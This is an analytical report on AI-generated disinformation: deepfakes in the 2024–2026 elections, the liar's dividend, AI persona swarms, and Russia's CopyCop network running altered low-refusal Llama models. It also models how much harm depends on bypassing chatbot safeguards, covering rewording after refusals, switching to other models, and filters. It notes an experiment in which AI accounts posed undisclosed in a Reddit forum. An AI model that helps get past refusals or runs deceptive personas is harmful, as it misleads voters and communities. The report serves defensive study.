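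An invented bank shows what would have to happen for a rumour to matter. Suppose it has one million customers with an average of £5,000 each, or £5 billion in total, and can pay out £750 million immediately. A rumour reaches one customer in five. If everyone who moves money takes all of it, then

withdrawals = customers reached × share who act × average balance

If 2% of the bank's 200,000 customers act, 4,000 people withdraw £20 million, with little effect on the bank. If 60% act, as the survey answers would suggest, 120,000 people withdraw £600 million. The bank could still pay, but would use four-fifths of its ready money.

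A much smaller number of customers could cause trouble in two ways. First, they might have large deposits. Suppose 10,000 of the million customers are businesses with an average of £150,000 each, and total deposits are still £5 billion. If half of these businesses left, they would take the whole £750 million, although they make up only one customer in 200. They would also have more reason to leave than most people, since British deposit insurance covers only the first £120,000 per customer at each bank.

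Second, withdrawals can cause more withdrawals. People see a queue or hear that a friend has moved their savings. If each customer who leaves prompts an average of *r* others to do so, and *r* is less than 1, then

total leaving = first to leave / (1 − *r*)

Starting with the 4,000 people who believed the rumour, and with an average balance of £5,000, the results are as follows.

| Further withdrawals prompted by each one (*r*) | Customers who leave | Money withdrawn |
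|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | £20 million |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | £40 million |
| 0.9 | 40,000 | £200 million |
| 0.98 | 200,000 | £1 billion |

The bank runs out of ready money when *r* reaches about 0.97. At 1 or above, withdrawals keep growing until the bank, the central bank or the government intervenes. The share of people who believe the first false post therefore matters less than how other customers react to those who leave. Deposit insurance lowers *r* because an insured customer has little to gain by hurrying. The example leaves out that banks can usually borrow from the central bank against assets they cannot sell quickly.

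Two cases fit this account, though neither involved AI. In May 2019, false WhatsApp messages claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to fail, and customers queued at some London branches to collect money and valuables, but the bank survived. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank collapsed. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, many of its customers were technology companies that knew one another, and it had just announced real losses. A false rumour would be most dangerous to a bank that already had weaknesses like these.

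## What has it done to elections and public debate?

Ballots are secret, so researchers cannot look up how people who saw a deepfake later voted. They have instead counted fakes, estimated their audiences and tested people's reactions in surveys. They found few deceptive deepfakes with large audiences in the 2024 elections. American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements for the 2026 midterms, but there is still no good evidence that these advertisements decided a race.

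### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and many people expected AI to flood that year's elections with fakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case that WIRED had collected from around the world. Half were not deceptive. For the other half, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and concluded that it would still have been cheap. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* and adds that people often share such material to show which side they are on.

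Not every deepfake deceives people, so counting deepfakes doesn't measure deception. In Indonesia, the party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. NPR (2024) reports that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, soon won the presidency. But most viewers must have known that Suharto was dead, and the son-in-law's win after the video came out doesn't show that it gained him any votes.

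The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during 2024 elections in Europe, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Most of the people who saw them already agreed with the message.

The best-known American case was a phone call in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Biden won the primary anyway. The federal regulator imposed a $6 million fine on the consultant who had hired the magician, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Two of the most damaging falsehoods of the 2024 campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread with little help from AI.

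The counts have large gaps. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* notes that its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the presidential election. A Purdue University team, which also included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500, going back to 2017. Collectors depend heavily on what journalists notice, so all of these collections would probably miss a fake that circulated only in private WhatsApp groups.

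A failure to measure an effect on votes also leaves room for a small one. To compare voters who saw a fake with similar voters who didn't, a researcher needs roughly

people per group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share who vote for the candidate and *d* is the smallest difference the study should have an 80% chance of detecting. If the candidate has about half the vote, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 40,000 people in each group. A survey with 500 in each group would reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more. The 2024 evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out one too small to notice but large enough to decide a very close race.

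### From Ireland to Virginia

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video of a bulletin from the public broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly denounced it, Meta removed it, and she won with 63% of the vote. The video may have kept some of her supporters at home, but nobody measured this, and such a wide margin would have hidden the effect.

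*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) gives a better idea of scale. The researchers ran a detection program on images from election posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and it classified about 6% as AI-made. Most of these were harmless or unrelated to politics. Harmful deepfakes received only about 0.12% of views on X. Any detector wrongly flags some real images, so the 6% is less certain than the general finding that harmful deepfakes had a small audience.

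Some American candidates used AI openly in 2025. In Virginia, the Republican John Reid debated an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi, his opponent for lieutenant governor, after she declined to debate him. In New York, Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake advertisement against Zohran Mamdani, his opponent for mayor, and soon deleted it. Both men lost, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Their defeats are weak evidence about whether the technique works, since nobody knows how they would have done without it.

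### Paid deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns had been wary of AI because they feared criticism from journalists and the public. PolitiFact quotes a policy analyst who thinks the Trump administration's use of AI imagery made it seem normal. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Spending was far higher in the 2026 cycle. The table shows the group's running counts for 2026 and the post-election total from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

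| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Late October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| After the election | No figure | $187 million |

The group counts an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if journalists or the advertising tracker AdImpact have identified it, or if the group's staff flag it and the team confirms the finding. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls this an undercount, because AI often leaves no visible sign. The count also includes ads that AI merely enhanced, so it is not a total for deepfakes. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) puts total campaign ad spending at more than $10 billion, so the known AI ads account for less than 2% of it.

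AFP's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) reports that by late October, Republican candidates or groups had sponsored 81% of the ads and Democrats 12%, and that only 27% of the ads carried an AI label.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of him beaming as he recited his own old social media posts, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). In June, a group aligned with Trump announced a six-figure ad buy for a deepfake of him singing in a dress about gender transitions for minors. Later, the campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, released one that showed him rewriting the Book of Genesis. Its script also used remarks he had really made, and an AI notice appeared only after 20 seconds.

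These ads resemble paltering (misleading people with true statements) more than outright invention, because they used real quotations to make a false scene seem fair. Without AI, a narrator could have read the posts over a photograph, but the deepfake also showed Talarico apparently enjoying them.

An ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, went further, showing him playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11" and including an invented family photograph. The group behind it, which is aligned with Senator Ted Cruz, labelled the ad as AI-made and spent more than $92,000 on advertising against El-Sayed. If a thousand views cost $20, that sum would buy 4.6 million views, though many would be repeat views by the same people. In Georgia, a Republican group showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments to cover up his "ugly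 record", with no AI label. Ossoff demanded that it be taken down.

Public accounts of these cases report spending but not how many people saw each ad, and none measures the ads' effect on votes. Talarico's victory is weak evidence for the usual conclusion, stated in the headline of an NPR report by Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The election went badly for Republicans across the country, and he might have won by more without the ads. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake, but this is equally weak evidence that such content sways voters, because losing candidates have an obvious reason to say so.

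There is some evidence that such ads can backfire. Researchers for the AAPC Foundation, which has ties to the political consulting industry, added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted them less and were less receptive to the message, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). That result applies to labelled ads, but most of the midterm ads had no label. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor said that a synthetic ad's emotional effect can persist even when voters recognise it as fake.

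Campaigns may also have aims other than changing votes. AFP reports that New York University's Center on Tech Policy thinks the ads are probably better at mobilising voters and raising money than at changing people's choice of candidate. The petition experiments described earlier fit that view, since most of the people a chatbot persuaded to sign already supported the cause.

Few voters could have been misled by asking a chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said they used one for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit in which answers to most questions about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If everyone in that 8% had asked one such question, about one in 200 American adults would have received a wrong answer. That many wrong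 answers would matter to election officials, but these are ordinary errors, and there is no sign that anyone bypassed a safeguard to produce them.

### Pictures that arrive before the facts

Election campaigns last for months, which gives opponents and journalists time to respond. After a shooting or an air strike, people want details that nobody has confirmed yet, and a false picture may be the only one available.

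On January 7, 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. People tried to remove the mask from images of the agent with AI tools, including Grok. The tools could not recover a face that the camera never recorded, so they generated false ones. These faces circulated with the name Steve Grove, and strangers blamed men with that name for the shooting. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had nothing to do with it. Reporters soon identified the agent, who had a different name.

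Federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in the same city later that month. Bystanders' videos of his death were genuine but unclear, and someone used AI to sharpen a frame. The resulting picture included details the camera had not captured and showed one of the agents without a head. A US senator displayed it on the Senate floor before his staff realised it had been altered.

Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* says the fakes after the two killings succeeded because of human vulnerability rather than technical sophistication, as people saw them before verified information was available. Many people who made or shared the pictures probably thought they were helping to reveal the truth. A request to sharpen a photograph is also usually harmless, so a safeguard that looks for malicious intent would have little to detect.

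Fakes can reach a huge audience in a crisis. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's fact-checking unit, BBC Verify, found that the three most viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views combined. Harmful deepfakes in the Canadian election had a far smaller audience.

How much a correction can achieve depends on how early it comes. Suppose half of a picture's remaining views occur in every period of *h* hours. After *t* hours, the share of its eventual views that have already happened is

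1 − (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

If *h* is six hours, 29% of the views have already happened after three hours, 75% after 12 hours and 94% after a day. In this invented example, even a perfect correction on the next morning's news would prevent almost none of the exposure, although it could still change the minds of people who had seen the picture.

### When a real recording is called fake

Because deepfakes exist, anyone caught on camera can now claim the footage is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that this is a bigger worry than people being fooled by AI-made media.

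In September 2025, for example, a video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. An official had already told *Time* magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but President Trump said the video was probably AI-generated, and that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. The incident was trivial, but a politician could dismiss a real video of a serious one in the same way.

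A denial becomes more plausible as fakes become more common, even if the politician who makes it has no connection with them. Suppose voters can't tell from a damaging recording whether it is real, and that politicians deny every fake but also half of the genuine recordings. If *f* is the share of recordings that are fake, the chance that a denied recording really is fake is

*f* / (*f* + 0.5 × (1 − *f*))

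When 10% of recordings are fake, fakes make up 18% of the recordings that are denied, so a sensible voter should usually disbelieve a denial. When half are fake, that share rises to two-thirds. The voter should then usually believe a denial, and some people who lie about real recordings will be believed too.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely denying real scandals in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read an invented response from the politician involved. In the false denials, the politician either said that nobody can know what is true any more or tried to rally supporters by accusing opponents of spreading fake stories. Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician, including among supporters of the other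 party, and did so more than an apology or silence.

The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video. That is reassuring only if people still treat video as stronger evidence than text. The study came out before realistic video generators were widely available, and a voter who has since seen dozens of convincing fakes may find it easier to dismiss a real clip. Repeating the video experiment with current voters would show whether this has happened.

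Chatbots can't be relied on to identify deepfakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. The AAPC Foundation's experiment also suggests that someone could make people distrust a real video by putting an AI disclaimer on it.

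It is less clear that deepfakes have damaged trust in news generally. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. More people were uncertain about the video than were deceived by it, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. But in the liar's dividend experiments, false denials did not reduce general trust in the media. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of several dozen countries also found that 40% of people trusted most news in 2025, the same share as in the previous two years, when image and voice generators were spreading quickly.

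Average trust could stay stable even if some people now doubt everything they see on social media but trust a familiar newspaper more. Behaviour could also change without affecting the average. One researcher told NPR after the 2024 elections that people had "just started to give up" on working out what was real, and someone who has given up may answer a question about trust as they did before.

### Scarce attention or invented crowds?

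Researchers disagree about whether making false content cheaper and better will do much more harm. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI were overblown. They answered three common worries:

- **Quantity.** The internet already holds far more falsehoods than anyone reads. Most people see few of them, while a small group of strongly partisan or distrustful people seek them out. More supply won't create more demand.
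- **Quality.** People could make convincing fakes with photo-editing software long before AI, and crude falsehoods already satisfy those who want to believe them.
- **Personalisation.** Tailored messages are not much more persuasive than general ones, and they still have to reach the right person.

Much of the evidence since then supports them. Tailoring messages made them little more persuasive in the large British experiments, harmful deepfakes drew few views in Canada, and most of the influence operations that OpenAI has exposed had hardly any audience. CopyCop, a Russian network, fills hundreds of fake news sites with AI-written articles, but it still has to attract visitors to them.

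The argument is weaker where somebody pays for attention or where demand suddenly rises. Campaigns bought airtime for the Talarico ads, so viewers did not have to look for them. In the hours after a killing or a missile strike, millions of people who normally ignore dubious accounts look for exactly what those accounts offer.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, raise a different objection, which is more about who seems to be speaking than what they say. The 22 authors include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who also worked on the conspiracy experiments. Schroeder and colleagues expect groups of AI agents to run large numbers of social media personas, each with its own history and style. These personas would join communities, respond to real members and adjust their messages according to what works. Older networks of automated accounts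 were much simpler. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, compare a swarm to "a coordinated social organism" rather than a megaphone.

The danger they describe is "synthetic consensus", a false impression that many independent people agree. For example, 40 residents might comment on a plan for a new clinic on a town's online forum, 30 of them in favour. If one operator adds 60 personas who oppose it, opponents appear to outnumber supporters by 70 to 30, and some real supporters may fall silent or change their minds. None of the 60 comments has to contain a false statement or persuade anybody by itself. The operator also doesn't need to attract an audience, because the forum already has one.

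This partly answers the demand argument, since people who would never look for propaganda still want to know what their neighbours think. *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy and may even go unnoticed* (Newton, 2026) quotes the team's warning that independence collapses "when one operator can speak through thousands of masks".

The paper is a forecast, however, and doesn't document a swarm that changed an election. The closest real test was an experiment by researchers linked to the University of Zurich, who let AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum in late 2024 and early 2025. Some accounts claimed relevant personal experience, for example as a trauma counsellor. The forum's members did not know about the experiment until the researchers told the moderators, and after strong criticism of its ethics the team decided not to publish the results. The experiment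 shows that AI personas can take part in a real community for months, but not that a swarm can manufacture consensus, because the accounts did not pretend to be a majority.

The two sides make different predictions, which platforms could check with data they already hold.

| Observation | Would favour Simon, Altay and Mercier | Would favour Schroeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False content becomes much cheaper to make | Its share of total views stays about the same | Its share of views or replies rises |
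| Who sees it | Mostly people who already seek out such content | Many members of ordinary communities |
| A platform removes a network of AI personas | The discussion barely changes | Real members' stated opinions shift back |
| People estimate what others think | Their estimates stay close to independent polls | Their estimates move towards the personas' view |

The removal test is the most informative of these, especially if a platform could remove personas from some randomly chosen communities before others and compare the two groups. Unlike a count of fake accounts, it would separate the effect of the personas from a real change in opinion. But the platform would have to find the personas first, and a successful swarm would look like ordinary disagreement among neighbours.

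## How much of the harm depends on bypassing safeguards?

When someone bypasses a chatbot's safeguards and publishes a false article, at least some of the harm would often have happened anyway. The marginal effect of the bypass is the additional harm it causes. Every estimate of this effect depends on an assumption about what the person would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. They might have used a commercial model that complies without a bypass, run an open-weight model, or worked without a model.

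Suppose a campaigner gets 100 articles a week from a bypassed chatbot but could have gotten 95 from an open-weight model or written 20 by hand. If every article does the same harm, the bypass accounts for 5% of the harm, and language models in general account for 80%. If the campaigner doesn't know how to run an open-weight model and can't find a chatbot that will write the articles without a bypass, the bypass accounts for the full 80%.

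### CopyCop's own models

The Russian network CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, is a well-documented influence operation that apparently runs its own models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 websites that the network created that year. Of these, 94 targeted Germany's federal election, 141 posed as French news outlets and 35 targeted Americans.

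Most of the articles are filler, real news that a language model rewrites with a pro-Russian slant, which makes each site look like a working news outlet. The operators then use some of the sites to publish an invented story, often with a deepfake or a fake whistleblower, and friendly influencers share it. When Recorded Future published its report, only six of the 35 American sites had carried such a story or appeared on social media.

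The main operator is John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who lives in Russia. The table shows how confident Recorded Future is in each part of its account.

| Claim | Main grounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models rewrite the news articles | Stray text from a model in published articles | "Almost certainly" |
| Dougan runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | Shared servers, other investigations and US government findings | "Very likely" |
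| The operators run altered models themselves instead of using commercial services | Dougan's remarks, a script and a login page | "Very likely" |
| The model is one of two popular altered versions of Llama 3 | A date in one article and Dougan's description | "Likely" in one passage, "potentially" in another |

At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased. He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, one altered to rarely refuse requests, and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train models on. In June he told French television that he did not rely on commercial services. The footage showed a script that used software for running models on one's own computer. A web address linked to him had also hosted a login page for a program commonly used to chat with such models.

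The US Treasury gave a similar account when it announced sanctions on December 31, 2024. According to ScienceBlog's *Moscow’s AI Machine*, the Treasury said the think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, had built an AI server in a GRU-funded apartment in Moscow to avoid outside oversight.

Dougan enjoys publicity, so his own statements would be weak evidence without the script, the login page and the Treasury's findings. The exact model is much less certain. One article included a model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023, but Recorded Future gives March 2023 as the cutoff for the closest Llama model, and notes that models often get this date wrong. Recorded Future also chose the two versions partly because they were the most popular.

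Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, independently tested the claim on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. They had seven models rewrite the articles and measured how much the text changed, on the theory that models alter AI-written text less than human text. The results pointed to the Llama 3 family, but also to models from Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models too. CopyCop may therefore have used more than one model.

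The team also found stray instructions or other traces of a model in 238 articles, or 9%. One article included the model's completed ten-point checklist, with items such as condemning President Macron, speaking well of Vladimir Putin and removing the names of other media.

In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that the data includes a simulation of a program Dougan wrote to spread AI-generated disinformation articles in bulk. The German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples of the data, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in it. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) adds that an associate with reported links to the GRU regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. The leak strengthens the evidence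 about who ran and funded the sites, but it is weaker evidence about which models produced the articles, because a homemade program can still send requests to a commercial service.

CopyCop's stories routinely reach Category 3 or 4 on the Breakout Scale and have reached Category 5. But the stories that spread were mostly the planted ones, which relied on deepfakes, staged interviews and influencers. The altered language models mainly produced background content.

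### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly, an older site that posed as an American news outlet, shows what this kind of operation could do without a model. The site had strong technical links to CopyCop, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023.

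Until September 20, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using a model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. An article from the first day carried a note naming OpenAI's GPT-3.

After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues measured this against an earlier, busier period because output had dropped in the two months before the change. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time. Copying is already quick, so some of the increase may have come from automating other steps. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

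The team also reports that the site covered a wider range of topics. It estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the article on topic *i*. An article about a single topic scores zero, and one that mixes many topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%. Individual articles therefore mixed more topics on average, but the site did not necessarily cover more topics, since a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of broader coverage, because the model could add the desired slant to mainstream stories that lacked it.

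Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from a set of twenty, ten published before the change and ten after. Both the older and newer articles increased agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The model therefore seems to have increased the number of articles without making each one more or less effective. The study didn't measure whether more people read the articles.

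The operators may not have needed to bypass any safeguards. Notes that the model left in some articles show that it was told to use a cynical tone towards NATO and a favourable one towards Republicans. A commercial model may well fulfil such requests for slanted writing, and the notes that Wack and colleagues quote show no sign that the operators tricked it. Among the slanted news, the site published more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, as well as members of Congress, repeated the best-known one, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

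The two cases allow a rough estimate of how much this operation depended on bypassing safeguards. Without a model, the operators could have gone on copying stories and published perhaps 40% as many articles, each about as persuasive. With a commercial model, they could have kept up the volume but would have risked losing their accounts, a risk the altered models removed. Most of the reach seems to have come from the planted stories and the influencers, which did not depend on an altered language model.

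### The case that safeguards matter little

CopyCop is good evidence that safeguards on commercial models do little to prevent disinformation. If Recorded Future is right about which model it used, a small model from 2024 was enough to fill hundreds of websites. More capable models might write better articles, but articles meant only to fill a website don't need to be good. A retrained model can also persuade people, since the retrained version of GPT-4o, which almost never refused, promoted conspiracy theories about as well as the standard version.

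Many people who want false content don't need an altered model. In the November 2025 audit, three of the six public chatbots fulfilled roughly half or more of the direct requests for false health articles. A safeguard on one company's chatbot has little effect if a competitor's free chatbot will write the same text.

Large campaigns also worked before language models existed. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached a large audience without them. At its peak around the 2016 election, it had a team of 400 people who produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to Williams and colleagues. CopyCop, which used a language model, published more than 19,000 articles a month in 2024, or about 4,400 a week. The model saved a great deal of labour, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the agency's staff also ran fake personas and Facebook groups, while CopyCop mostly rewrote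 other people's news.

Campaigners can also repeat one message instead of writing many. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same human-written text. These campaigns exploit the fact that people tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly. Copying still works for websites too. The fake Russian institute that OpenAI exposed in 2026 had filled its site almost entirely with other people's articles.

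### When people move to another model

How much a safeguard prevents depends on what people do after a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a commercial chatbot for one false article, and all would get it if there were no safeguard. The safeguard stops 900 of them, and the other 100 get past it. If half of the 900 give up and the other half get their article from another model, the safeguard prevents 450 articles.

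The result is 550 false articles instead of 1,000. The company's own records show a 90% drop, but the real drop is 45%. More generally, if *s* is the share of attempts that the safeguard stops, *m* is the share of stopped people who move to another model, and *c* is the share of them who succeed there, then

share of articles that remain = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m* × *c*

In this example, the result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. If the second model fulfilled only half of the requests, the result would be 0.325.

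With the same numbers, if the safeguard had also stopped the 100 people who got past it, 50 of them would have moved to another model and produced their articles there. So only 50 of the 550 articles, or 9%, exist because of the bypass. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of people who move, assuming they always succeed.

| Stopped people who move to another model | Articles that remain | Articles that depend on the bypass |
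|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 550 | 50 |
| 90% | 910 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 |

The example treats all articles as equally harmful, but the people who move are probably more determined and may have larger audiences. Suppose each of the 450 articles the safeguard prevented would have had 20 readers, while each of the other 550 has 2,000. The safeguard then prevents 9,000 of 1,109,000 readings, or less than 1%. If harm comes mostly from a few well-organised groups, even a large fall in the number of false articles may reduce it only slightly.

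### What safeguards still achieve

The argument from CopyCop applies best to groups with technical skill and a sponsor. It is weaker for someone who wants to deceive a local Facebook group but gives up after a refusal. In Yang and colleagues' test of DeepSeek and OpenAI models, someone who stopped at the first refusal would have obtained fewer than half as many false statements as the researchers, who kept rewording their requests. Casual misuse can still cause harm, because a false post occasionally spreads widely even if its author had no plan or audience.

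Safeguards can also make an organised campaign more difficult. Recorded Future thinks that CopyCop's altered models follow instructions less reliably, which makes it harder for the operators to avoid mistakes that reveal the use of AI. For example, stray text in published articles helped investigators recognise the sites as AI-written. But DC Weekly published similar text when it used OpenAI's model, so carelessness explains at least some of the mistakes.

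Money was probably a smaller obstacle. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, reports that Dougan received virtually no money for his work, yet he ran hundreds of sites. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers, so cost might have been a bigger obstacle for a group without a sponsor.

A commercial provider can also detect an operation even if the model never refuses a request, as OpenAI did with Dark Clark, the Russian campaign in Latin America. The operators' internal reports covered wages and hiring and firing decisions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The same group spread a fake recording in which a water company employee said that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

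Dark Clark's operators could probably have used an open-weight model for their reports, as CopyCop apparently did for its articles. They used ChatGPT instead, perhaps because it was more convenient or wrote better. Operators may therefore keep using commercial services for some time after they have an alternative that is safer for them.

Refusing requests can make campaigns harder to detect. A skilled group that is refused may switch to a model on its own computers, where no provider can see what it does. A provider that lets the group continue can learn more about it, but the provider's model may help the campaign in the meantime. The best choice depends on how harmful the requested content is and how likely the group is to leave. An exposed group can also start again. After the BBC revealed DC Weekly's Russian links in December 2023, several very similar sites appeared within months.

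### A lead of about three months

Safeguards on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, matter more when those models can do something that open-weight models can't. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how many days an open-weight model lags by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

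The gap changes with each release. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights became public on November 4, then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results from 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train models on private questions, so the longer estimate may be closer to the real difference in ability.

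If open-weight models catch up in about three months, a safeguard on a new ability delays its misuse by roughly that long. The delay is now zero for slanted news articles, because much older open-weight models can write them. For an ability that open-weight models still lack, such as running a large group of convincing personas for weeks without human help, the delay might cover an election campaign.

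These estimates compare general abilities such as reasoning and coding but don't directly measure how well a model can deceive people. They also assume that a campaign can run the best open-weight model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the eight-billion-parameter models that Recorded Future thinks CopyCop used. A small group may therefore have to rent expensive hardware or use a weaker model. A group trying to exploit a sudden crisis also couldn't wait for open-weight models to catch up, as a group preparing for an election a year away could.

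## Which defences work, and where do they stop?

Two defences have good experimental support. Some chatbots refuse to write a known health myth however the user words the request, and fact-checkers' warnings make people less likely to believe false headlines. But refusals can't stop a campaign that runs its own model, and a warning comes only after somebody has found and checked the falsehood. Watermarks, detectors, AI labels and laws help in some of these cases, but most of them depend on a platform or reader looking for a mark.

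### Refusals that depend on the substance

A model can respond to the wording of a request or to the text it would produce. In the November 2025 audit, Gemini seemed to respond to the wording.

In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method called "safe completions", in which a grader scores the model's finished answer rather than the apparent intent of the request. The grader penalises harmful answers according to how much damage they could do and rewards safe answers for being useful. A model trained this way should give the same answer even if a user says the sunscreen article is for a novel.

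ChatGPT's consistent refusals in the audit fit that account because it was running GPT-5.1. But Copilot, running the closely related GPT-5, fulfilled most of the requests, so a developer's training doesn't guarantee how another company's product will behave. Developers can also train a model to stay truthful when an operator tells it to mislead, and GPT-5.2 mostly stayed truthful in the conspiracy experiments.

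Filters can catch some of what training misses. In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters that check both requests and answers, using 10,000 machine-written attempts to get help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, or 3,800 in every million, and increased computing use by about 24%.

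A filter for false health claims would probably do worse, because it has to distinguish false claims from true ones. Baydili and colleagues describe a system called CER that picks out the medical claims in a text, searches the PubMed database for relevant papers and checks each claim against them. It beat earlier methods on three sets of test claims. Such systems can still make mistakes when the papers they find are outdated or contradict each other.

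Cost is another obstacle. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, checking an article cost about 12 times as much as writing it, so few companies would check every answer this way. Blocking a short list of well-known myths, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, would be cheaper but wouldn't stop new ones.

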